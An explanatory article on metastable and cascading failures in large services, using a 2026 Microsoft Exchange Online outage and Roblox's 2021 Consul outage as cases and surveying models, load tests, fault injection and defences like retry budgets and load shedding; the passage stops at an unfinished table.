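Microsoft has two gateways of different designs, and services can move between them when one has trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. This added load and changed the kind of traffic the servers handled. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, which Information Age obtained and quoted in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), isolated servers began to fail in some regions during this period.

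Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Lamanna said the reduction "had no impact on its own", as quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). The last condition was the daily peak in traffic from the United States.

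Microsoft's final report describes the combination as within normal operating limits for a gateway without the defect. To see how all three conditions could be necessary, suppose that at the US peak each server normally carries 70% of the load at which it would freeze.

| Condition at the US peak | Load on each server, as a share of the load at which it freezes |
|---|---|
| Normal | 70% |
| 14% of servers missing | 81% |
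| Teams adds a quarter to the traffic | 88% |
| Both | 102% |

Both changes together would bring the load to only 51% at half the peak traffic. The figures for the normal load and for Teams are invented, but they show why engineers could have approved either change if they checked it separately.

Such coincidences are too rare for any practical waiting period to catch reliably. If Teams uses this gateway on one working day in 20, and a seventh of the capacity is missing on one day in 20, the two coincide on about one day in 400, assuming they are independent. Three months contain about 65 working days, so the chance of seeing the combination in that time is 15%.

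### From a few servers to four-fifths of them

When a server froze, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to healthy servers. This is normally the right response, but here it raised the load on the remaining servers and made them more likely to freeze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. With 80% of the servers down, each remaining one would receive five times its usual traffic, even if nobody retried.

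Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) follows the collapse from outside, using data from Kentik, whose software tracks internet traffic for broadband providers. Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes of the start. After an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

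Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. The partitions did not stop this failure, because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint, and the Office applications moved to other paths, and Kentik's data shows that their traffic followed its normal daily pattern. Exchange Online could not leave the gateway "for scale reasons", a phrase quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

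The following times are in UTC and combine Microsoft's reports with Kentik's measurements.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive the first high-priority alert |
| 17:33 | Exchange traffic begins to collapse in Santiago and Chicago |
| 17:52 | Traffic has also collapsed in London, Brazil and India |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the overload comes from missing servers, not from extra traffic |
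| 22:00 | Restarting servers and changing some of them has not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to restore the earlier code |
| About 11:20 | Exchange traffic begins to recover widely |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | Microsoft's official end of the disruption |

### Why restarted servers failed again

Within an hour of the collapse, responses from Exchange Online were about 73% below the level expected for that time of day, and they stayed there. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level as Outlook and phones kept retrying. At that peak, there were about six times as many attempts per response as usual (1.68 ÷ 0.27). Kentik's data cover only customers of the providers that use its software, so Microsoft's own figures may differ.

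A server that restarted received this traffic immediately and froze again. Meanwhile, two of the three conditions that had set off the outage ended, as teams had moved away and the US peak was over. Connection attempts also eased overnight, but the responses did not recover.

Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, and its persistence after the trigger supports the term. But the classification is uncertain because the defect was still on the servers. Widespread recovery began only after engineers had started removing it, so the traffic data can't show how long the backlog alone would have kept healthy servers down.

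Microsoft applied the repair to a large part of its infrastructure at a time, in some cases half a region or more. Releases ordinarily start with one machine, but one repaired machine would have been useless here. Suppose a region has 100 servers, each of which can accept 100 connections per second, and waiting clients make 4,000 attempts per second. If engineers bring back one server, it receives all 4,000. If they bring back ten, each receives 400, still four times what it can handle. They need to bring back at least 40 at once. With 50, each server would receive 80 attempts per second, which leaves a margin for the jump in attempts when service returns and the waiting clients reconnect together, as Kentik's data shows they did at 11:20.

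For the same reason, it is hard to test a repair on a few servers. Even a correct fix would appear to fail, because waiting traffic would overload those servers. By 22:00 on the first day, Microsoft's engineers had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the faulty components and changed a subset of the servers, all without success. Some of those changes might have worked on a larger share of the fleet. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed to handle so many unresponsive servers.

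### How long did the outage last?

Microsoft gives the duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, while Kentik's data shows a little under 18 hours. Microsoft counts from 16:20, when engineers received the first alert, to 16:10 the next day. Kentik's period runs from 17:35, when a collapse in traffic was visible across many providers, to about 11:20 the next day, when traffic began to return widely. Microsoft's figure therefore includes an extra 75 minutes of partial trouble at the beginning and almost five hours of gradual recovery at the end.

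Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, also counts nearly 18 hours, but for a different period. Redmond's organisation began receiving email again at around 10:00, more than an hour before Kentik saw a broad recovery. Redmond also noticed that Microsoft's service history gives a start time of 10:05, which appears to be a mistake. According to the final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft declared the incident resolved even later, at 04:15 on 14 November, after it had cleared delayed email and watched the service for a further 12 hours.

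An individual user's outage could have been shorter than any of these periods, because access varied by region and by how people connected. The traffic data is a better guide to when most people had no email, while Microsoft's time span is a better guide to how long the service was impaired.

### Roblox, October 2021

The gaming platform Roblox had fifty million daily users when it suffered an even longer outage, which lasted 73 hours, from 28 to 31 October 2021. One contributing factor was a feature that reduced the load on a system. Engineers had introduced the feature step by step over several months.

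Roblox ran more than 18,000 servers, according to its own report (Roblox, 2022). Its programs constantly read from Consul, a directory made by HashiCorp, to locate one another, and wrote to it to report their own condition. At Roblox, Consul ran on ten machines. Earlier in 2021, Roblox had upgraded Consul to get a feature called streaming, which distributed updates with less processor time and network traffic. Engineers switched it on for some services, saw the expected savings, and gradually extended it to others.

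On 27 October at 2 p.m. Pacific time, they switched it on for the service that routes Roblox's traffic. They also gave that service 50% more machines to prepare for the end-of-year rush. Everything worked for almost a day. At 1:37 p.m. on 28 October, one Consul server showed a high processor load, and three hours later the number of players online had fallen to half its normal level. Writes to Consul, which typically took less than 0.3 seconds, now took about two.

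The engineers tried several explanations before they reached the right one.

| Suspected cause | What the engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware | Replaced one Consul machine | No improvement |
| Too much traffic | Moved to faster machines with 128 cores instead of 64 | No improvement |
| A damaged internal state | Restored a copy from the start of the outage | Healthy at first, then slow again |
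| Too many programs reconnecting | Disabled all non-essential uses of Consul and reduced health checks from every minute to every ten minutes | Healthy at first, then slow again |
| Too many cores | Returned to machines with 64 cores | No improvement |
| Streaming | Switched it off | Writes returned to normal speed |

They reached the last row at 3:51 p.m. on 30 October, more than 50 hours after the first symptom. By then, they had found by measurement that the processors spent most of their time waiting for locks in the streaming code.

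HashiCorp's engineers explained that streaming passed its updates through fewer internal channels than the older method. Only one thread can use a channel at a time, so having fewer channels saved work under normal load but made more threads compete for each one. When many programs were reading and many were writing, this competition blocked the writes. The larger machines made it worse because they had two processors, each with its own memory, and sharing data between processors is slower than sharing it within one. Returning to 64 cores did not fix the problem, so the extra cores had worsened the contention but had not caused it.

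Engadget's *Roblox comes back online after three-day outage* (2021) reports that Roblox's first public statement attributed the failure to growth in the number of servers and ruled out a peak in player traffic. This fits the later explanation, since the directory's load depended on how many programs used it, and Roblox had just added machines. Each step of the rollout had also increased the number of streams from the same Consul machines, even though streaming reduced their work overall. Services already using streaming could therefore run well for months without showing what would happen when the next one joined.

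A separate fault slowed recovery. Some Consul servers remained slow even without streaming, because the software that stored Consul's log kept a list of the free space in its file and rewrote the whole list with every entry. The list had grown to 7.8 megabytes, while an entry was 16 kilobytes or less, so each write was nearly 500 times larger than necessary. During the outage, the engineers kept those servers from becoming the leader. They then rebuilt the caches and readmitted players in steps of about 10%.

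### Would a longer canary or a rollback have helped?

At Microsoft, a longer canary release would have made little difference. The change had already run on the whole fleet for more than three months, far longer than any wait in the staged rollouts described so far. Even if one machine in a small canary had frozen, the canary would also have lacked the feedback between servers that spread the failure.

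The July rollout was over by November, so an alarm tied to it could not have caught the failure. An automatic rollback would not have helped either, because on a regularly updated fleet, the previous version in November would probably have contained the July change too. Office Watch reports that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because this one was months old. Removing it eventually worked, but the engineers first had to identify it, and they began restoring the earlier code 15 hours after the first alert.

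The Roblox case is less clear, because the first symptom appeared 23 hours and 37 minutes after the last step, so a 24-hour watch would just have covered it. But the alarm would have had to link a slow directory to a setting in the traffic-routing service, which had worked normally all day. Roblox's monitoring also depended on Consul, so engineers lost much of their information during the failure.

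The Hacker News commenter yashap found it odd that Roblox apparently never tried reversing its recent Consul changes, and argued that restoring service should come before finding the root cause. Switching off streaming later worked, which supports this argument. If the engineers had done it on the first afternoon, they might have avoided most of the outage, though the log fault might still have caused trouble. But they may not have counted streaming as a recent change, because they had used it for months and its latest extension had handled a full day of normal traffic.

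### What might have helped

A load test on the newest servers, with a realistic mix of Exchange and Teams traffic, would have had a good chance of exposing Microsoft's defect. But realistic scale alone is not enough. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a scale similar to Roblox's but missed the problem, which occurred only when there were many streams and the data changed rapidly. Testers need to vary such conditions together, including ones that are harmless separately.

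Operators can also measure the lock directly. In the earlier example, a 64-core server handling 30,000 requests per second uses the lock 60% of the time, although its users notice no delay. A 16-core server at full load reaches only 32%. Comparing the time cores spend waiting for locks on old and new hardware could reveal a shrinking margin before any server freezes. Engineers would need to know which lock to measure, or record waiting times for all of them. Roblox has since added alerts that warn when Consul approaches the condition that caused its outage.

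The isolated server failures that followed the Teams move were a warning to Microsoft. In the example with invented loads, either moving Teams back or restoring the missing servers before the US peak would have prevented the collapse. Recognizing these failures as a warning is easier afterwards, because servers in a large fleet regularly fail for unrelated reasons. An alarm for several servers freezing in the same way soon after a large shift in traffic would be more specific than one for individual failures.

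Working partitions could have confined the failure to fewer regions, though they would not have prevented it. Operators can find out whether partitions hold only by testing them, for example by deliberately overloading a small one and checking that its traffic does not spill into the next. A second gateway large enough for Exchange would also have given its traffic another path. The services that could use other paths suffered far less, which is good evidence for keeping two different designs in operation. But the second gateway would need enough spare capacity for all of Exchange's traffic, and that capacity would be idle for almost the entire year.

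Engineers could also keep a way to disable each change long after its rollout. Roblox had such a switch for streaming, and Consul's write times returned to normal once the engineers used it. They took more than two days to decide to try it, however, so a switch is most useful together with a list of all changes to the affected system, including those that began months ago and reached full use only recently. Developers must also maintain and test both the old and new versions of the code, and an old version that nobody has run for months may no longer work with the current system.

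## Can models or full-load tests find the danger before release?

Microsoft's defect ran on every live server for three months before the conditions that exposed it occurred together. Instead of waiting for such conditions, engineers can use a model to calculate how a system would respond to a trigger, or put the system under heavy load and see what fails. Modeling takes few resources and harms no users, but it covers only what engineers have put into the model.

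### A queue that never drains

One of the simplest models, by Haeberlen and five co-authors, leaves out what requests contain and counts them as tokens that move between queues in rounds. In its retry example, the server handles three requests per round and the queue holds at most ten. Clients send one copy for each waiting request above four, up to three per round. The copies take an extra round to reach the queue.

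The table follows two bursts of requests. No new requests arrive after either burst.

| Round | Burst of ten: requests waiting | Copies joining the queue | Burst of nine: requests waiting | Copies joining the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The queue is empty by the seventh round after the burst of nine. After the burst of ten, the server handles three requests in every round and three copies replace them, so it stays busy forever with old work. If clients could send only two copies per round, the server would handle requests faster than copies arrived, and the queue would drain.

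The model defines metastability by comparing two copies of a system, only one of which has been through a trigger. If both can receive the same requests from then on and still differ forever, the trigger has left the system in a metastable state.

Haeberlen et al. prove that this can happen only if some quantity in the system depends, directly or through other quantities, on its own earlier value. Otherwise, the system's output would depend only on the requests of the last k rounds, for some fixed k. After k rounds, a trigger would have no influence, and the two copies would behave identically.

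The converse of the theorem is false. In a plain queue without retries, the number of waiting requests depends on the number in the previous round, yet the model has no metastable state. Nearly every service has a queue, so the theorem alone can rule out metastable states in very few services.

To settle the other cases, a program can run two copies of the model from different starting states and search for a repeating pattern in which their outputs differ. The retry example is easy to search because it has at most 176 states (11 × 4 × 4). Ten queues with room for 100 requests each would have more than 10²⁰ states. The researchers describe their examples as toys and have not yet shown how to build such a model from a real service.

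The model also shows that a trigger doesn't have to be a spike. One example fails when a load of five is followed by a load of four, a sequence that a test raising the load step by step from one to ten would never produce.

### Amazon's chain of models

Real services have too many settings to test every combination. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, which would take about 85 years to test at 45 minutes each. Isaacs and colleagues therefore use fast, rough models to choose the few cases worth testing.

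An engineer describes the service in a few lines: how often requests arrive, how long each one takes, how many threads serve them, how long the queue can get, and when clients time out and retry. The description leaves out what the service does and represents each request as a delay. Several methods use the same description.

| Method | What it represents | Time needed | What engineers check it against |
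|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing model | Average rates of arrivals, completions and retries | Seconds | The simulation |
| Simulation | Each request, timeout and retry | Minutes | The emulation |
| Emulation | Real servers and communication software, which wait instead of doing the work | Hours | The stress test |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more | |

In the worked example, a server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the tipping point in the queueing model is about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to be retried. Beyond that point, both numbers tend to grow.

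The simulation confirmed the danger. The load returned to 5 requests per second after ten minutes at 15, but the server did not recover in the remaining half hour. With a queue limited to 35 requests, it did recover, because it can work through 35 requests in 3.5 seconds and so answers every request it accepts before the client's timeout. The rule that a safe load is below C/(1 + r), which holds for any queue length, would allow this server only 1.7 requests per second. Unlike that rule, the model shows how much a short queue helps.

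The emulation also stayed overloaded with the longer queue. But retries made up a 20% higher share of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained why. They ask engineers to confirm each prediction with a stress test, because they think the models have little practical value without one.

### Predicting how long recovery takes

The same six researchers work out the mathematics in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, published in October 2025. Their model tracks two numbers: u, the requests at the server, and v, the requests waiting to be retried. Let λ be the number of new requests per second, μ the number the server can complete, τ the timeout in seconds and ρ the number of retries allowed. On average, the queue then changes each second by

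λ − μ + (ρ/(ρ + 1)) × v/τ.

In the example, λ is 9.5, μ is 10, τ is 9 and ρ is 3, so the change in the queue is −0.5 + v/12, where v is the number of requests waiting to be retried. The queue shrinks when v is below six and grows when v is above six.

The number of waiting retries, v, depends in turn on the length of the queue. When the queue is short, almost every request is answered in time, so v falls. A new request with about 90 others ahead of it has a roughly even chance of timing out. At v = 6, the number of waiting retries starts to grow once about 7% of new requests time out, which the formulas predict will happen when about 75 requests are in the queue. The recovery times the researchers computed also begin to rise sharply when the queue has room for about 75 requests.

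The formula also predicts how far operators must reduce the load. At 8 new requests per second, the change is −2 + v/12, so the queue grows only if more than 24 requests are waiting to be retried. The model allows at most 20, so the queue always shrinks. A simulation at 8 requests per second recovered quickly, while one at 9.5 was still overloaded ten minutes after the spike.

These predictions needed some fitting because the original model's queue lengths differed from the simulation's. The researchers ran 200 simulations, half from an empty state and half from a full one, then adjusted the model's arrival rate to 9.43 and its timeout to 10.54 seconds. The model and simulation then agreed closely. But the researchers treat the simulation as the truth, so comparing the two cannot reveal anything that both leave out.

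A larger example has two servers in a row. Clients send 0.5 requests per second, and the second server can complete 2.8. But clients can retry up to five times and the first server up to three, so one request can become 24 attempts, and 0.5 requests per second can become 12. Retries can therefore overload the system even though it looks stable at first glance in the model's diagram. The researchers calculate that the system's starting state would keep affecting its behavior for about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, so an overload could last far longer than operators could tolerate.

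Isaacs and colleagues report that models with up to three servers were enough to reproduce many of the problems they studied at a large cloud provider, within hours instead of weeks. They do not say how many problems the models predicted in advance or how many they missed. The mathematics also covers only retry storms. The researchers can represent slow error handling by giving some requests a longer processing time, but acknowledge that a realistic model of garbage collection could become very complicated.

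### Parts that steady themselves and disturb one another

Farahbakhsh and colleagues want engineers to find the danger without knowing the feedback loop in advance. They object to defining metastability as lasting overload because overload is a symptom. An engineer who sees an overloaded server will try to reduce its load, but in their retry-storm example it would be enough for the server to answer new requests before retries, so that it wastes less time on requests it has already answered.

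In their alternative, engineers define a number for each part of the system to measure how far that part is from its normal state. For a server, this could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For a client, it could be the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. The number must be zero when the part is in its normal state, and the part's own actions must never increase it.

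A metastable fault is a loop of components in which each one can push the next further from normal, or fail to bring it closer. In a retry storm, the client resends requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then answers duplicates of requests it has already answered, which doesn't help the requests still waiting.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure can occur only in a system with such a fault. Their result rules out metastable failure in more systems than the token model's theorem does, including a plain queue, which has no other part to disturb. A fault may still do no harm, because the same parts can also help each other recover. The outcome depends on the order of events, which depends on timers, queues and the operating system.

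The oscillating servers at the gaming platform show why the order of events matters. Suppose the service needs ten servers, a server takes 60 seconds to wake up, and the control program treats a server as failed after 10 seconds without a signal. If three servers crash, the other seven miss their signals and are asleep long before the first three replacements wake up. Those three must then carry the whole load.

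To study such cases, the researchers wrote Nyx, a small programming language for describing parts, messages and timing. Nyx starts a model from many random disturbances and draws arrows showing where the model tends to go next. It ran 1,000 simulations of a 40-server cluster in about three minutes. Some arrows pointed towards normal operation and others pointed away from it.

The researchers then designed a control program that waits before putting a server to sleep. The wait must be longer than the waking time and the signal timeout together, so more than 70 seconds in the example. Their proof has three steps:

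- The control program always has enough servers running or waking up to reach the required number.
- All the replacements wake up before any of the old servers go to sleep.
- Once enough servers are running, none is overloaded, their signals arrive on time, and the program orders no more of them to sleep.

Engineers could have written the proof before the incident, because it does not require them to know why servers miss their signals. However, it assumes that the crashes eventually stop, that commands arrive reliably, and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are running. The researchers tested the new program only as a model. A drawback of the longer wait is that a server that is truly stuck stays in service longer.

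A proof covers only the interactions in the model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that designers rarely model temperature, so a proof would probably miss the loop in which a load balancer treats an overheated machine as idle. Engineers can also use the method to find possible repairs for a loop they already know. For the emptied cache, the researchers propose that the application never abandon a random selection of its database requests, so that some answers always reach the cache.

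### Changing a whole cluster

A test on the real system contains every loop, including those that nobody has thought of. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) reports that thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Each setting can have a test plan with several phases, which specifies the servers, measurements and limits for each phase. In one example, a new setting goes first to 20 servers and then to a full cluster with thousands. A plan might require that users click on links almost as often on the changed servers as on the others.

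The cluster phase can reveal faults that 20 servers cannot. Suppose a fault occurs only when two changed servers communicate, and 20 of the fleet's 5,000 servers have changed. If servers contact each other at random, about one exchange in 62,500 is between two changed servers. In a fully changed cluster whose servers communicate mainly with each other, nearly every exchange is. The cluster's own database also receives the full extra load, as in AWS's regions, but resources shared with other clusters do not. A test on a quiet day still does not include a trigger.

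Changes that passed review still caused serious trouble. BestHub's summary of Facebook's system reports that 16% of its high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration. One of the three types of error was a load problem that engineers found hard to predict. A canary stopped one rollout when it detected that logs were overflowing. In another case, the canary rejected a change, but the engineer released it anyway and a rare timing fault crashed servers.

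A company also has a limited number of clusters to test in. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that more than 99% of Meta's services use the same configuration system, which receives several sets of changes per second at peak. Even at one set per second, giving each its own cluster for ten minutes would require 600 clusters. Operators therefore must reserve these tests for the riskiest changes or test several changes at once, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

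### Moving real users onto one site

Unlike a whole-cluster canary, Facebook's Kraken changes the load rather than the software. It moves live user traffic onto one or more data centres to measure how much they can carry (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, *Kraken*, 2016). After each move, it checks delays and error rates to determine whether to move more.

A load test can double the traffic to one data centre by diverting a small share of live traffic from the others. If ten data centres share the load equally, moving about 11% of the traffic from each of nine to the tenth doubles the demand on its servers, caches and databases, with the same mix of requests that real users send.

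Facebook chose this approach because it did not trust models to stay accurate. *Kraken* argues that modelling is not feasible when user behaviour, software and service dependencies change constantly. By 2016 Kraken had been in use for three years, managed the traffic of 1.7 billion users and had improved hardware use by more than 20%. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say that automatic adjustment largely removes the effect on users, because Kraken can respond to early signs of trouble.

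The 20% is a gain in efficiency and does not show how many dangerous loops the tests found. Raising the load gradually is a poor way to find them. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second, receives 700, and has clients that retry each failed request once. If engineers raise the load slowly to 900, almost no requests fail, so there are almost no retries. The service looks healthy in the test, although a retry storm could persist at any load above 500.

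A test that correctly measures capacity can make a metastable failure more likely if operators use the result to run the service closer to its limit. If they raise its normal load by 20%, from 700 to 840 requests per second, a trigger needs to remove just over 160 requests per second of capacity to start a queue, down from just over 300.

### Searching for loops by breaking things

Engineers can create a trigger by fault injection, deliberately causing errors or delays in a running program, but a loop may need several unusual conditions at once. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) uses the Kinesis failure of July 2024 as an example. A test would have exposed that loop only if it had included nearly idle shards and placed enough of them on one server to delay that server's status reports.

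CSnake looks for each step in a chain of faults in a different test, then joins the steps. It runs a test normally, runs it again with one injected fault, and compares the two runs. If a second fault appears only in the run with the injected fault, CSnake records that the first fault can cause the second. It then searches these records for cycles in which a fault ends up causing itself. Before joining two steps, it checks that the program reached the shared fault in a similar way in both tests.

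It found one such circle in HBase, a database that divides its tables among many servers. Three separate tests supplied the steps:

- In a test that created many tables, a delay in assigning parts of tables to servers led to errors.
- In a test with three servers, the same error led HBase to exclude a server. The program that spreads the load needs at least three, so it failed.
- In a longer test of that program, the failure led HBase to repeat the assignments over and over, which created more work for the servers.

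None of HBase's own tests met all the conditions for this failure. In HBase and four other systems that store or process data, *CSnake* reports 15 previously unknown loops, of which developers had confirmed five and fixed two. A simpler method, which injects one fault and checks whether it causes itself, would have missed 11 of the 15. Two existing tools that test systems from the outside, each tried on one system, found none of the five loops that CSnake found in those two systems.

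CSnake also raises many false alarms. After grouping similar results, it reported 121 possible loops, of which the researchers judged 17 to be real, including two that appeared in two versions of the same system. Many of the others were ordinary competition between tasks that the developers already knew about. When the researchers allowed at most one injected delay per loop, the reports fell to 54, of which 16 were real. The researchers say that engineers who know the system can dismiss most false alarms fairly easily.

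Nobody knows how many loops CSnake missed, because there is no complete list for these systems. CSnake can find a step in a loop only if an existing test exercises that step. Like the tools for finding scalability bugs, it does not show how much load or how large a trigger a failure needs. Qian and colleagues could not try it on the Kinesis failure itself because they did not have the program's source code or tests.

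### Which outages would these methods have caught?

A model could have revealed the danger behind Slack's 2022 outage. Engineers knew that the cache protected the database, so they could have calculated what would happen if the cache lost part of its contents. The calculation would have needed to include the query that searched every part of the database when a single cache entry was missing. A load test that moved extra users onto the service would probably have missed the problem, because a full cache would have answered most of their requests.

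A model would have been little help with Facebook's overloaded network cables, because engineers did not suspect the rule for reusing connections. Real traffic produced the failure for more than two years without revealing the cause. So a test can show that a system fails and still leave engineers unable to predict the next failure.

Microsoft's outage is an argument for testing on live servers, because a model that used processing times from the smaller test machines would have missed the worst contention for the lock. But the extra traffic could have frozen servers that were handling users' email, and the engineers did not yet know how to recover frozen servers.

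The methods are therefore more useful together. Fault injection can point to a possible feedback loop, a model can estimate the load and trigger that would make it dangerous, and a live test can check that estimate. The live test must include the trigger, such as a brief loss of capacity or an emptied cache, so it is riskier than a test that only adds load.

Engineers also need a safe way to stop such a test, because a retry storm can continue after the load returns to normal. Before the test, they must make sure they can send most or all of the site's users to other sites. Suppose ten sites can each handle 1,000 requests per second and each carry 700. If one fails, the other nine can take over its load by carrying about 778 each, but until it recovers, a smaller trigger would be enough to overload them too.

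## How can a system be built to recover from overload?

Models and tests miss some feedback loops, so engineers also try to build services that recover from overloads nobody predicted. A retry storm ends if any step of its loop stops. Engineers can delay the retries, limit their number, keep the queue short, or change which requests the server answers first.

### Waiting before a retry

A client that uses exponential backoff doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four, eight and sixteen. Suppose 10,000 machines lose their connection to a server that can accept 1,000 connections per second. If each machine retries every second, the server receives ten times as many attempts as it can accept. Once the waits have grown to 16 seconds, it receives 625 attempts per second on average, which it can accept.

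The average only helps if the attempts are spread out. The machines all lost their connections at the same moment, so they would also retry together, and the server would receive 10,000 attempts in one second and then none for the next 15 seconds. Engineers therefore add a random delay, called jitter, to each wait. Google warns that without jitter, even a brief network fault can produce waves of retries that amplify themselves.

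Backoff does less for a website where new users keep arriving. In the earlier retry example, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second receives 700, and clients retry once. If they wait 16 seconds before retrying, the queue has 16 seconds to drain after a short trigger. But if the failure lasts longer, the delayed retries start to arrive at 700 per second, on top of 700 new requests. The safe load is still 500 requests per second, because waiting doesn't reduce the number of retries. Long waits also slow recovery after the repair, since a client that has just begun a 64-second wait stays disconnected for another minute.

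### A budget for retries

A retry budget limits the number of retries, usually to a share of a client's requests. With a budget of 10%, 700 new requests per second can produce at most 70 retries per second, no matter how many requests fail. By the retry condition, the service is then safe if 1.1 × L is below C, so the safe load rises from 500 to 909 requests per second.

Suppose another program cuts the service's capacity to 600 requests per second for one minute. At the end of that minute, about 9,800 requests are waiting. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the service receives 770 requests per second and clears the queue in about 40 seconds. Without the budget, it would receive 1,400 per second and never recover.

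Whether a service recovers can depend on exactly how retries are limited. A 2018 conference presentation published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, limits retries to 10% of a client's total requests, including retries, which gives a safe load of 900. Google suggests a fixed number, such as 60 retries per minute for each running copy of a program. With 100 copies, this allows 100 retries per second, and the service in the example recovers. With 400 copies, it allows 400 per second, which is enough to keep the service overloaded. A fixed limit that works in a small fleet may therefore fail in a large one.

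A budget does little harm when few requests fail. *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* (Ghadge, 2024) calculates that if 1% of requests fail at random, a single retry raises the success rate from 99% to 99.99%. The 10% budget allows all of those retries. If 30% fail at random, retrying every failed request once would reduce failures to 9%, but with the budget 23% of requests still fail. Both calculations assume that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is untrue when retries cause the overload.

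### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in a client stops it from sending any requests to a failing server. In an example from DZone, the breaker opens after ten errors in a row, and every request then fails immediately without reaching the server. After 30 seconds, the client sends one test request. If that succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, it stays open.

A circuit breaker that opens after ten failures in a row blocks new requests as well as retries, so the server can empty its queue at almost any load. But users get only errors for at least 30 seconds, even if the server needed only five to recover. The threshold is also hard to choose. If half of all requests fail at random, ten failures in a row occur after about 2,000 requests on average, and the breaker then also blocks the half that would have succeeded. If one request in ten fails, ten failures in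 a row almost never occur, although a feedback loop may already be building up.

Closing the breakers is risky too. If many clients close them at about the same time, the full load returns at once, possibly to a service whose cache is still empty. Slack's engineers had to readmit users in small steps for this reason.

### Refusing work early

A server that sheds load limits the number of requests it holds and refuses the rest, so it can answer each request it accepts before the client times out. For services with fairly steady traffic, Google recommends a queue at most half as long as the number of threads. If each request takes 100 milliseconds, the queue then adds at most 50 milliseconds of waiting. Gmail often uses servers with no queue at all.

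Refusing a request also takes work. Google's *Handling Overload* notes that refusing a simple lookup in memory can take almost as much work as answering it. In the retry example, the server receives 1,400 attempts per second during the storm. If a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, the server can still answer about 955 of them per second. If it takes half the work, the server can answer 600, and if it takes more than 71% of the work, refusals alone would use the server's whole capacity. A client that has received many refusals can spare the server this work by rejecting some of its own new requests before sending them.

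Load shedding also works against loops that involve no retries. In the earlier cache example, 3,000 requests per second reach a database that can answer 300. None of them are retries, so a retry budget would make no difference. If the database rejects 2,700 requests each second, it answers the other 300 in time, the application stores those answers in the cache, and the cache refills.

At first, however, nine requests in ten fail, and the choice of which ones to refuse matters. Suppose a page needs ten successful requests and the server refuses half of all requests at random. Only one page in 1,024 loads completely. If the server instead refuses every request from half of the users, the other half notice nothing. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends refusing requests from a consistent group of clients like this. It also describes a milder measure, in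 which Google Search searches less of its index when overloaded.

### Answering first attempts first

A server can also end a retry storm by changing the order in which it handles requests. In the example, 700 of the 1,400 attempts per second are first attempts. If the server handles those before any retries or older requests, it can answer them all in time. Their clients then have no reason to retry, and the server can use its remaining capacity of 300 per second to clear the queue.

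Metadata's *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026) models a retry storm in which the server counts new and duplicate requests separately. The server can complete three requests per round and receives at most two new ones. If it always takes new requests first, a backlog of new requests shrinks by at least one per round, no matter how many duplicates are waiting.

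For this to work, clients must label their retries, as the USENIX presentation suggests, and each server must pass the label on. Otherwise, when a frontend server retries a request, the database treats the resulting query as a first attempt. Answering the newest request first is simpler because it needs no labels. Google gives the example of a web search that has waited ten seconds, whose user has probably refreshed the page already. However, a user who keeps waiting may never get an answer.

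Brooker objects that many systems cannot rank their requests by importance, because the requests depend on one another in complicated ways or because the business dislikes the ranking.

### Partitions

Partitions, such as the cells at Kinesis, limit how far a loop can spread, but they do not break it. InfoQ's *Uber Redesigns M3DB Sharding with Subclusters to Limit Failure Impact* (2026) describes how Uber divided M3DB, a database for measurements taken over time, into groups of fixed size. This limits how many other machines depend on any one machine, even as the database grows.

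The drawback of partitioning is that groups cannot share spare capacity. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700, and one customer suddenly sends 100 more. If the service runs as a single group, it can handle the total of 800. If it is divided into ten groups that each receive 70 requests per second and can handle 100, the group that serves this customer receives 170 and fails. Partitions can therefore cause more overloads while making each one smaller. They also need testing because they can fail to contain an outage, as Microsoft's did with Exchange Online.

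### How defences multiply

Google's *Managing Load* reports that no single method keeps load stable, so the company combines several. But engineers usually add defences to one program at a time, and the combined effect can be harmful.

Retries are the clearest case. A program that allows three retries makes up to four attempts. If three layers of a service each do this, one user request can cause 64 attempts at the database (4 × 4 × 4). The table applies the retry condition to a database that can handle 1,000 requests per second.

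| Rule for retries | Safe load with one retrying layer | Largest number of attempts per user request with three layers | Safe load with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
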